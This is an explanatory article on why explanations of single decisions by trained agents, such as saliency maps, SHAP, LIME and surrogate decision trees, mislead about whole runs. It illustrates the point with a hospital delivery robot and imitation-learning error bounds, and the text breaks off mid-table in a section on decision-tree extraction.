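# Why explanations of individual decisions mislead about an agent's trajectories

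## What is the difference between explaining a decision and predicting a run?

Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Researchers developed most of its methods for systems that take one input and return one output, such as a label for a photograph, and the explanation accounts for that output. Many newer systems take a long series of actions, and what matters is where the series leads. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work on such systems and concluded that existing explanation methods are largely limited to isolated steps. People nevertheless read an explanation of one step as evidence about later steps, an inference that can fail even when the explanation is correct.

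### A robot in a corridor

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, acts and observes the result. One example is a delivery robot in a hospital corridor ten cells long. A door on the left of cell 10 leads to the ward it delivers to, and a door on the left of cell 6 leads to a storeroom with no other exit. At each step the robot can move forward, turn left through a door, or wait. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed, is a trained neural network. When the corridor is empty, the network moves the robot forward nine times and then left into the ward. A run is one execution of the task from start to end, and the horizon T is the number of steps in the run, here ten.

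A state is the whole situation at one step, including where the robot stands, who else is in the corridor and which lights are on. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and observations that make up the run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to distinguish agents from static predictors. A static predictor computes y = f(x), and an explanation of it covers one input x and its output y. An agent produces a trajectory (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), and success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. This is also true of an agent built on a large language model (LLM), whose actions include calls to tools such as a search engine or a booking system.

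The state distribution is how often each state occurs when a given policy is in control. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as the distribution of states at step t when the policy has chosen every earlier action, averaged over all T steps. For the robot in the empty corridor, each of the ten cells gets one tenth and the storeroom gets zero. If a different policy turns left at cell 6 and then waits, the first six cells get one tenth each and the storeroom gets four tenths, even though the building is the same. By contrast, a classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

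If the robot's sensors reveal the whole state, the probability of a trajectory is a product:

P(trajectory) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The other factor, p(s′|s,a), is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It is part of the dynamics function, which describes how the environment changes by itself and in response to the agent (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Explaining one decision involves only one π factor, but predicting the run requires all of them and the dynamics.

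### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to one output. For agents with cameras or screens, the usual form is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made such maps for agents that play video games. For each small patch of the screen, they blurred the patch, recomputed the network's raw scores for the possible actions, and measured the patch's importance as half the squared difference between the old and new scores. For the robot about to turn left at cell 10, the map might highlight the ward's door sign.

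Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It gives each feature a positive or negative number, and these add up to the difference between the average output and the output being explained. Suppose the network's probability of turning left averages 0.10 over all inputs and is 0.96 at cell 10. Two features matter, the sign and the light coming through the doorway. The expected output is 0.80 if only the sign is known and 0.30 if only the light is known. Adding the sign first raises the output by 0.70, and adding it second raises it by 0.66, so the sign's SHAP value is the mean, 0.68. The same arithmetic gives the light 0.18, and the two values add up to 0.86, the difference between 0.10 and 0.96.

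A local surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the policy near one input. The best known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME switches parts of the input off at random, runs the original model on each altered version, and weights the outputs by how close each version is to the real input. It then fits a linear model with a small number of features to the weighted outputs. The user receives a short list of weights showing, for example, that the sign counted strongly for turning left, the light weakly for it, and the obstacle against it. LIME is closely related to attribution, since Lundberg and Lee showed that its linear model has the same additive form as their attribution method.

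A global surrogate imitates the policy across all states. A decision tree fitted to the robot's recorded choices might have these rules: if the next cell is occupied, wait; otherwise, if there is a lit doorway on the left, turn left; otherwise, move forward. Following one path through the tree explains one decision. The tree's fidelity is the share of checked states in which it chooses the same action as the agent, so fidelity is also measured one decision at a time. Fitting such a tree is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded examples, with the agent as the expert.

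The fourth kind is the agent's own stated reason, if it produces language, such as "I turned left because the sign shows Ward 3." The agent may give this reason after acting, as a justification, or before acting, as step-by-step reasoning. Chaduvula and colleagues caution that these self-reports can differ from what drove the behaviour, particularly when tool results or stored memories dominate the later choices.

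### Prediction as the test of an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed testing whether an explanation has given its reader a correct picture by having the reader make predictions. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must name a change to the input that would alter it.

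Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a controlled experiment on whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. They call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and in their counterfactual version people predict the output for an edited input. Participants studied examples of a model's behaviour, made predictions, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted again. The test inputs differed from the explained ones so that no explanation could give the answer away. A person can score well on such a test just by knowing the right answer, so they balanced cases where the model was right against cases where it was wrong. They also required a prediction for every input. Across five methods and more than 2,100 responses, they found few clear gains. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on tables of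 personal data, where the model predicted income, and by about one point on film reviews. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats the reader of an explanation as forming a mental model, a function that assigns to each new input either a predicted output or "cannot tell". An explanation is general if it lets the reader predict outputs for many unseen inputs, and precise if those predictions are right. If the reader still cannot tell what the output will be, the explanation has been of little use but has caused no error.

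An explanation of an agent's decision misleads when a reader who has it makes wrong predictions about what the agent will do over a run, such as whether the robot reaches the ward, how long it takes, and which doors it goes through. Whether the explanation is true is a separate question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes "faithfulness", which is agreement with the model's decision process, from simulatability, which is usefulness to someone predicting the model's behavior. Suppose the robot moves forward at cell 5 because the next cell is clear. That may be the complete truth about cell 5, but a reader who concludes that the robot moves forward whenever the next cell is clear will expect it to go past the ward.

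Explanations still carry some predictive information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every tested model's self-explanations helped other models predict its answers, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The benefit depends heavily on the form of the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had one LLM predict how another would answer a second question about a passage, with and without an explanation of its first answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, after-the-fact justifications raised them by 3 to 4.5, and naming the most influential word changed almost nothing. One model's reasoning improved predictions of that model by 24 points and of other models by about 18, so some of the benefit is information about the passage rather than about the model.

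When an LLM is the reader, a high score at predicting the model's outputs can reflect what the LLM already knew about the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave LLM readers only a task description and the names of the possible labels. On several datasets, these readers still matched the model's outputs more than 70% of the time, though always naming the correct label would have scored 50%. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

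For agents, the setup of these experiments matters more than any of the scores. In all of them, the experimenter chooses the new input and gives it to the reader, who only has to predict one output. In a run, the agent's last action helps produce the next input, so the reader has to predict the states as well as the agent's choices.

### Three ways for the forecast to fail

The decision tree's maker records ten runs in the empty corridor, 100 states in all, and compares the tree's choice with the robot's in each state. The storeroom is dark on nine mornings and lit on the tenth. On that morning the robot's network relies on the sign and passes the storeroom, while the tree relies on lit doorways and turns left. They disagree in one state out of 100, so the tree's fidelity is 99%. A forecaster would let the tree drive a simulated robot. On the tenth morning, the simulated robot enters the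 storeroom at step 6, and there is a shelf in the next cell. The tree's rule for occupied cells is to wait, so the robot waits until the run ends. Its last five actions all differ from the real robot's, and one of the ten forecasts wrongly predicts that the delivery fails.

The fidelity score was accurate for the states it covered, but these did not include the storeroom, because the real robot never went in. Ross and colleagues trace the problem to standard statistical learning's assumption that test cases come from the same source as training cases. A learner in control breaks this assumption because it influences its own later inputs. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon. Santana gives the example of a navigating learner that slightly misjudges a turn and ends up in a dead end it has never visited, where it has no good basis for choosing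 what to do.

A perfect copy of the policy would remove this failure but not a second one, which occurs when the agent itself reaches unfamiliar states. Suppose the hospital extends deliveries into the night, when the corridor lights are off, the sign is unreadable, and the storeroom is lit. The daytime attribution at cell 10 gave the sign 0.68 and the light 0.18, and both numbers were correct. A reader who concludes from them that the robot steers by signs will expect it to pass the storeroom. But no SHAP value determines what the network does with an image that has no readable sign, and the robot may well turn left at cell 6. The inputs now differ from those on which anyone checked the explanation, a change known as covariate shift, and one wrong turn then takes the robot to even less familiar states.

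Greydanus and colleagues found a likely case of overfitting in an agent that played the table-tennis game Pong. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Watching it play, they first supposed that it lured the opponent to one side and aimed for the other. But saliency maps showed that while it set up the shot, it attended to little except its own paddle, not even the ball. They inferred that it had overfitted to this opponent, learning a precise routine that worked because the opponent and the ball moved deterministically. Its record of wins would then be a poor guide to how it would play against anyone else. The researchers learned of this problem from the explanation, but could not use it to predict the result against another opponent.

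The remaining failure can occur even when the copy is accurate and the environment is unchanged. If the robot is in cell 4 and an obstacle is in cell 5, the robot waits, because the policy responds to whether the next cell is occupied and not to what occupies it. The attribution gives nearly all the credit to "next cell occupied". If the obstacle is a visitor, she notices the robot and steps aside, and the delivery arrives a step or two late. If it is a parked bed, the robot waits until the run ends. The decision and the attribution are the same in both cases, but the runs differ because of the dynamics, p(s′|s,a), which the attribution does not include.

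Collecting more attributions does not help predict a run. Ten attributions, one for each step of a recorded run, describe only choices in states that have already occurred. To predict the next step, a forecaster would need to know how the action changed the corridor and what the policy does in the resulting state, and the attributions provide neither. A surrogate also lacks the dynamics, but it returns an action for any state, so a forecaster can connect it to a simulator, though this carries the risk illustrated by the storeroom. Chaduvula and colleagues, who also compared attributions with execution logs experimentally, require that a SHAP or LIME explanation of an agent's step come with the actions that were available, the state variables on which the choice depended, and some way of combining the local explanations into an account of the trajectory.

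Even for a single step, it is harder to judge whether a saliency map is correct for an agent than for a classifier. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that each decision is part of an overarching policy. In a common type of game-playing agent, the value assigned to an action combines how good the current state is with how good the action is in that state. A bright patch on the map may therefore mark something that matters to the agent's general prospects but has little to do with why the agent chose a particular action.

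### What explaining one decision is good for

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, write that an explanation faithful to a model's behavior near one case may not be faithful to the model as a whole, and that one explanation is not enough to judge whether to trust the model. They proposed showing users a varied set of explained cases instead. They also showed that explanations are good at exposing bad reasons. One of their text classifiers, built to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject.

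In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Similarly, an engineer who sees that the robot's attribution at cell 10 falls on the light and not on the sign learns which cue the network relies on, and can repair the network without predicting any runs.

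Some questions concern only one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that local explanation suits a person who wants to know why a lender rejected a particular loan application, while understanding general patterns suits scientific work and the search for bias. The applicant doesn't need to predict the lender's later decisions. Likewise, if the robot clips a visitor's foot at cell 4, she is entitled to ask why it moved forward at that moment, and an accurate account of that step answers her question.

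## How can an account that is right at almost every step be wrong about the run?

In the hospital example, the decision tree had a fidelity of 99%, but one delivery forecast in ten was still wrong. Researchers in imitation learning have worked out how much damage such an error rate can do, because a robot that learns from human demonstrations has the same problem. If we treat the agent as the expert and the surrogate as the learner, the learner's error rate on the states the expert visits is 1 minus the surrogate's fidelity.

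A person's mental model can also be a surrogate. If someone reads an attribution and concludes that the robot moves forward when the next cell is clear and otherwise waits, that conclusion is a surrogate with two rules. It gives an action for every state, so it has a fidelity, and the same limits apply to it.

### From steps to runs

Let eₜ be the probability that the surrogate would choose a different action from the agent in the state the agent reaches at step t, and let e be the average of eₜ over all T steps. A fidelity of 99% means that e = 0.01.

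Suppose the agent and the surrogate run in two copies of the same environment. They start in the same state, and chance falls the same way in both copies, so a visitor appears in one corridor exactly when she appears in the other. (Probability theorists call this a coupling.) The two stay in the same state as long as they choose the same actions, so they can separate only at a step where the surrogate disagrees with the agent in a state that the agent itself has reached. The probability of such a disagreement at step t is at most eₜ, so the probability that the two trajectories differ at all is at most the sum of the eₜ, which is Te.

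So the surrogate's probability for any event in the run, such as reaching the ward, is off by at most Te. The error in expected total cost can be larger. If each step costs between 0 and 1, a run that separates can cost up to T more than it should, so the expected total cost is off by at most T × Te = T²e. Ross and colleagues state this second bound as J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e, where J is the expected total cost, π the learner and π* the expert, and they credit it to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. In the storeroom example, T = 10 and e = 0.01, and the error exactly reaches the first limit, Te = 0.1, or one forecast in ten.

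The proof assumes that the forecaster's simulator is correct. If the simulator instead moves to the wrong next state with probability d at each step, the copies can separate for that reason too, and the limit becomes T(e + d). A forecaster who cannot tell whether the obstacle in the corridor is a visitor or a parked bed has a large d at that step, however good the surrogate is.

Fidelity also leaves out how the disagreements are spread over runs. Suppose 100 recorded runs of 100 steps contain 100 disagreements among their 10,000 states. If each run contains one disagreement, every forecast departs from the real run. If all 100 fall in a single run, the other 99 forecasts are perfect. Fidelity is 99% in both cases. The share of runs with at least one disagreement is more informative, and anyone with the records can compute it. If 59 new runs contain no disagreement, a forecaster can be 95%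 confident that fewer than 5% of runs contain one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. The forecast probability of any event is then within 5 percentage points of the true probability, whatever the horizon, provided that future runs take place under the same conditions.

### What 99% agreement allows

The number of wrong steps in a forecast depends on how an error affects the steps after it, which e does not measure. The table gives the expected number of wrong steps per run under four assumptions.

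| What an error does to later steps | e = 0.01, T = 100 | e = 0.001, T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.05 |
| The first error is permanent | about 37 | about 1.3 |
| Each error reverses the effect of the one before (Kääriäinen's formula) | about 29 | about 1.2 |
| Worst case, T²e | 100 | 2.5 |

For the second row, suppose the surrogate has the same 1% chance of a first error at every step. The chance that it is off course by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding these chances over 100 steps gives an expected total of about 37 steps off course.

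The third row comes from an example by Kääriäinen (2006) that Ross and colleagues describe. A learner predicts the next item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but afterwards it has to use its own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4e) + 1/2,

which is 28.7 for e = 0.01 and T = 100. The formula fits a sequence with two possible values, in which one slip makes every later item wrong until another slip puts them right again. Because slips can cancel, the total is lower than 37, and in a very long sequence about half the items are wrong.

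A surrogate can reach the worst case by choosing the wrong action at the first step of every run and agreeing with the agent in every other state the agent visits. In runs of 100 steps, it is right in 99 states out of 100, but if nothing can undo the first step, every step of every forecast is wrong.

These are worst-case results. Ross and colleagues call the quadratic bound tight, which means that some problems reach it, not necessarily most. At 99% fidelity over 100 steps, the surrogate's forecast could be nearly perfect or worthless. Over 50 steps with e = 0.001, Te is 0.05, so the surrogate's probability for any event is off by at most 5 percentage points. The same guarantee over 100 steps would require a fidelity of 99.95%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in execution, and recommends running the full task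 as well as measuring the error on held-out data.

### When one wrong action costs little

Some of the robot's mistakes do more harm than others. If it waits once for no reason and its normal policy then takes over, it arrives one step late. If it turns into the storeroom, which it cannot leave, it loses the rest of the run. Recoverability is how little harm one wrong action does if the original policy takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues measure it with a number u, the most that one wrong action, in any state the learner visits, can increase the expected future cost when the expert makes every later decision.

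If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate e on the learner's own states, its expected cost is at most J(π*) + uTe, where J(π*) is the expert's expected cost, T is the number of decisions, and u is the most that one disagreement can add if the expert makes all the later decisions. The proof starts with a run in which the expert makes every decision, then gives the learner the first decision, then the first two, and so on until the learner makes all T. Each step changes one decision, in a state the learner has reached, and adds cost only if the two disagree there. Together, the T steps add at most uTe in expectation. With e = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 2, compared with 100 in the worst case. If u is close to T, the bound on the extra cost goes back to about 100.

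The argument also works for the probability of an event, if the cost of a run is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. Then u is the most that a single action can change the event's probability. If no action can change it by more than 5 percentage points, the forecast is off by at most 5 points for e = 0.01 and T = 100. The general limit Te is 1 for the same numbers, which gives no information. If a single action can decide the event, u is 1 and the two limits are the same.

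The task's recoverability does not help a surrogate tested only on states the agent visits. In the proof, the expert takes over after the wrong action, but in a forecast the surrogate has to recover on its own, through states where nobody has compared it with the agent. For example, a driving agent that corrects every small drift leaves few records of large drifts, so a surrogate fitted to those records may never learn to correct them.

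When u is large, a learner can fail disastrously even if it rarely disagrees with the expert on the states it reaches itself. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. If the learner drives straight off the edge, the expert would go straight from then on, so the two agree at every later step. A run of 100 steps could contain a single disagreement. Their remedy, AggreVaTe, weights each disagreement by its consequences. It runs the learner up to a random step, tries an action, lets the expert finish the run, and scores the outcome. The learner then trains to avoid actions that lead to bad outcomes. A surrogate with few rules could use this method to reserve them for states where the choice of action matters.

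### Fitting the surrogate where it will go

The uTe bound needs a surrogate that agrees with the agent on the surrogate's own states, but nobody knows which states these are until the surrogate has run. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, finds them by repetition. For a surrogate, the steps are:

1. Record some runs of the agent and fit the surrogate to the agent's choices.
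2. Let the surrogate control new runs, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Refit the surrogate to all the data collected so far, and go back to step 2.

After several rounds, the user keeps the surrogate that does best in validation. In early rounds, the agent can make some of the decisions in step 2, so that a poor first surrogate does not fill the data with states that a better one would never visit.

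In the hospital, the data would include more and more mornings with a lit storeroom, each labeled with the network's answer, "forward". These cases make the refitted tree more likely to check the sign as well as the light. Step 3 would take a human expert a long time, because it involves labeling thousands of unfamiliar situations, but a trained agent can label each one with a single evaluation of its network. Step 2 is harder, since the surrogate needs a simulator or permission to act in the real environment. VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees from trained agents, builds on this procedure.

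Ross and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT, at least one learner in the sequence has an expected cost of at most J(π*) + uTε + O(1). The O(1) term does not grow with T. ε is the average disagreement of the best single learner in the allowed class, measured on the states that DAgger collected. When u is small, the added cost from imitation errors therefore grows in proportion to T instead of T². *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) restates this improvement for agents built on language models.

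DAgger cannot make ε smaller than the class of trees allows. If the tree still tests only for occupied cells and lit doorways, it can't distinguish a lit storeroom at cell 6 from a lit ward at cell 10. The network outputs "forward" for one and "left" for the other, but any such tree must give the same output for both.

### Cloning whole runs

Plain cloning fits a learner to recorded runs and never queries the expert again. For more than a decade, researchers expected it to do worse as tasks got longer because of the quadratic bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this need not happen if the learner trains with the logarithmic loss. For each recorded state, the learner assigns a probability to every action, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the expert's action.

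The benefit comes from summing these losses over a run. A trajectory's probability is a product of the policy's factors and the environment's. The environment's factors are the same for every candidate policy, so the candidate with the lowest total loss makes the recorded runs, taken as wholes, most probable. Foster and colleagues use the probability ρ that the learner and a deterministic expert disagree at least once in a run. ρ is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because their trajectories coincide until the first disagreement. The proof can therefore move from the expert's states to the learner's without introducing a factor of T.

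For an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected payoff falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of recorded runs, R is the range of a run's total payoff, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The horizon does not appear in the formula. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the delivery arrives, R is 1. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 2,800 recorded runs bring the shortfall below 5 percentage points, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

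This is consistent with the T²e bound, which still holds for a surrogate with a given e. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, fitting the surrogate to more runs reduces the share of runs with any disagreement at a rate that does not depend on T.

Foster and colleagues trained neural networks as experts, then trained imitators to copy them over runs of different lengths, or horizons. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and the Atari game BeamRider. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs could not earn more. The gap between imitator and expert did not depend on the horizon in Walker2d, and it shrank slightly as the horizon grew in BeamRider. The gap did grow with length in a task that required closing brackets in the correct order. Foster and colleagues explain that longer bracket sequences need a more complex expert,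 so the imitator has more to learn.

The result assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, that the total payoff stays within a fixed range, and that the expert is deterministic. A separate rule for each step would make the number of candidates grow with T. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the expert chooses at random, the error falls with the square root of n, and when every step can earn up to 1, the number of runs needed can grow with T² even for methods that query the expert.

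The recorded actions must also come from the policy that the learner is supposed to match. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose actions are replaced by noise a fraction η of the time, while the learner's target is the clean expert. The number of recorded runs that plain cloning needs includes a factor of (1 − η)⁻⁽ᵀ⁺²⁾, which is about 46,000 for η = 0.1 and T = 100. If the learner can query the noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches, the number grows only as a power of T. A developer would have this problem when using training logs, in which an agent takes random exploratory actions, to forecast the same agent with exploration switched off.

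The most important assumption for explanation is that the candidate policies include the expert's own. Foster and colleagues ensured this by giving the imitator the same network architecture as the expert.

### Surrogates that are too simple

People who build explanations choose surrogates that are smaller than the agent. A tree with a dozen leaves is readable because it leaves out most of what a neural network can represent. These papers study imitation rather than explanation, but there is strong reason to infer that a surrogate chosen for simplicity usually falls outside the guarantee of Foster and colleagues, unless the agent's network happens to follow a simple rule.

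Imitation researchers call this condition misspecification. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, distinguish it from errors caused by too little data or an imperfect search for the best candidate. More data or computation reduces those errors but cannot remove misspecification. Their example is a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get there. Similarly, a surrogate can agree with the agent in the later states of a run but never reach those states when it is in control.

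Foster and colleagues also show that the shortfall can depend on the horizon again under misspecification, when no candidate matches the expert exactly. If the best candidate disagrees with the expert at a rate ε per step, cloning that scores candidates by counting disagreements can fall short by an amount proportional to RTε, however many runs it learns from. Cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids this dependence only if some candidate is close to the expert in a much more demanding sense, which limits how improbable the candidate may make anything the expert does. A tree that predicts a single action with certainty fails this test at its first disagreement with the agent, because it gave the agent's action a probability of zero, which makes its logarithmic loss infinite. To pass, its leaves would have to give probabilities rather than single actions.

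*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the misspecified case and mentions copying a strong model into a weaker one as an instance. It measures the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions of whole trajectories, which is zero when the distributions are identical. In its example, some candidate lies within ε² of the expert, but cloning with the logarithmic loss picks one whose distance is of order Tε². If ε² is 0.001 and T is 100, a good surrogate exists, but the method returns one about a hundred times further away. The paper also proves that every method that fits one step after another must lose a factor of order T in some problem, even with unlimited data. However, the best candidate's distance in the problem constructed for that proof is only 2⁻ᵀ, so the proof shows little about errors of ordinary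 size.

The loss is avoidable in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a method that removes the factor of T by comparing candidates in pairs, according to how probable each makes an entire run. The optimisation is impractical for large classes of policies, but for a short list of K candidates, a computer can compare every pair in time proportional to K²nT. Fifty candidate trees and 1,000 runs of 100 steps would take about 250 million elementary operations, which a laptop can easily handle. Comparing every pair seems better suited to explanation than to robotics, since someone looking for a readable surrogate may well have only fifty candidates.

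Experiments agree with the theory on the direction of the effect. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that could see the full state of a simulated body, then copied them into learners that saw only the last few observations and so could not match the experts everywhere. Song and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and adjusted the scores for run length and for average error in predicting actions. The shortfall of plain cloning grew strongly with the horizon, and that of DAgger grew less. They contrast this with similar tasks in which Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall stayed flat, and suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of the growth than a shortage of data. A surrogate that sees only a handful of named features lacks information in much the same way as their learners.

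In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) varied the learner's size directly. The experts were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 units each. In all four control tasks, cloning and DAgger did well when the learner was as large as the expert and got worse as the learner shrank, so DAgger's extra queries did not make up for a learner that was too small. Even the smallest learners were networks rather than explanations, but this result is the closest available test of what happens when a copy becomes simpler than its original.

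They also introduced a method, OVI, that performed well even with two units per layer. It queries the expert on the learner's own states but looks for actions that lead to equally good results rather than copying the expert's choices. In a further, artificial task, OVI closed the gap in reward much faster than DAgger, but the difference between its trajectories and the expert's did not shrink at all. This is a success for imitation, but it means that a surrogate used to explain an agent can match the agent's score while misrepresenting how the agent achieves it.

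Ross and Bagnell describe a case in which a limited learner cannot match both an expert's decisions and their outcome. At a fork, an expert driver takes a short, narrow road between cliffs. No available learner can drive that road safely, but some could take a longer, safer one. A surrogate that copies the expert's choice at the fork will forecast a crash that the expert would avoid, while one that takes the safe road will forecast the arrival correctly but get the route wrong. Which is the better explanation depends on whether the reader wants to know where the agent will end up or how it will get there.

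### Actions on a continuous scale

The coupling argument counts a step as correct only if the surrogate and the agent choose exactly the same action. That works for discrete actions such as "forward", "left" and "wait". But if the action is a steering angle, a surrogate that turns the wheel 2.1 degrees when the agent turns it 2.0 counts as wrong, and small differences like this will probably occur at every step. The error rate e is then close to 1 even for an excellent copy, which makes the limit Te useless. The relevant quantity is the size of the deviation, which the environment can enlarge or reduce. A deviation of a tenth of a millimetre reaches about 1.4 metres after 100 steps if it grows by 10% per step, but becomes negligible if it shrinks by 10% per step.

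Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that error can grow exponentially in T even in systems that look safe. In the problems they consider, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially both under no control and under the expert's control. For some of these problems, any smooth, deterministic learner trained only on the expert's recorded runs makes an exponentially larger error in execution than the error achievable on the expert's states. The horizon-free result for the logarithmic loss does not help here, because it requires a closeness between policies that a learner cannot reach when the expert is deterministic and actions are continuous, as *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) also notes.

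The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recorded runs which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any policy the learner adopts to match the records destabilises one of the two worlds, and small errors grow there. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning drifted further and further from the expert's path. Sending no control signal, or a random one, gave larger errors at first than any of the learned policies, but smaller ones in the end, because the errors from these signals did not accumulate.

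Simchowitz and colleagues also identify conditions that avoid the problem. Plain cloning works with limited growth of error if the expert keeps the system stable and the recorded runs are spread widely enough over the possible states. More complex learners can also avoid the negative result, for example by using action chunking, which commits to several actions at a time, or a diffusion policy, which draws actions from a flexible probability distribution. In the simulation, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary cloning, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with deliberately collecting more varied demonstrations. If the system can be unstable without control, however, there are some problems that no method can solve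 by learning from recorded runs alone.

The negative result covers smooth, deterministic learners, and a simple formula that explains a continuous action, such as "steer in proportion to the distance from the lane centre", is of this kind. Such a formula is therefore a riskier basis for a forecast than its small average error suggests. But this is again a worst case, since the proof shows that difficult systems exist, and a particular car or robot arm may not be one of them.

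A forecaster who knows the dynamics can check whether small deviations grow. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) represents the difference between the current state and a recorded one as a vector z, whose rate of change is approximately Az. The matrix A combines the dynamics of the robot and its surroundings with the policy's sensitivity to changes in the state. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, small deviations shrink. *Stable-BC* penalises policies that fail this condition during training, and reports better results than earlier methods in simulations and with a robot arm that played air hockey. The condition applies only near the recorded states, and it does not guarantee that the policy is right. A surrogate can satisfy it by stopping where the real robot would have continued its task.

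## Does agreement on recorded steps predict what a system does when it acts for itself?

Researchers can test a copy of an agent in two ways. In an open-loop test, they give the copy recorded states and compare its choices with the recorded ones, so its choices do not affect which states come next. In a closed-loop test, they let the copy act, and its choices affect the states it faces next. Fidelity is measured in an open-loop test, but a forecast of a run depends on how the copy behaves in a closed loop. The worst-case limits allow almost any relation between fidelity and closed-loop behavior, so only experiments can show how the two are usually related.

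Some of the experiments use decision trees fitted to trained agents, and others use driving models trained on records of expert driving. A driving model imitates the expert as a surrogate imitates an agent, although it is not an explanation. Driving researchers have directly measured the gap between the two tests.

### Decision trees that take control

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted controllers whose safety a computer could prove, so they converted neural networks into decision trees. Their method, VIPER, follows the same loop as DAgger, in which the tree controls new runs and the agent labels the states the tree reaches, but it gives some states more weight than others. Many trained agents have a Q-function, Q(s,a), which estimates the total reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its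 usual policy afterwards. VIPER weights each state by

V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a),

where V(s) is the reward still to come if the agent makes every choice itself, and the second term is the reward still to come after the worst possible action. The weight is large in a critical state, where a wrong choice can ruin the rest of the run, and close to zero where the choice hardly matters. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to these weights.

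An example in the paper shows why the number of wrong actions is a poor guide to what a policy does when it acts for itself. Suppose an agent starts at cell 0 in a row of cells numbered from −10 to 10, and can go left, right or down. Going down from cell −9 leads to a reward of 33, and cell 10 holds a reward of 32.5. No other cell gives a reward, and choosing an action that isn't available in a cell ends the run. The agent goes left nine times and then down. The table compares it with two simple policies.

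| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions in the states the policy itself reaches | 1 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Wrong actions in the states the agent reaches | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
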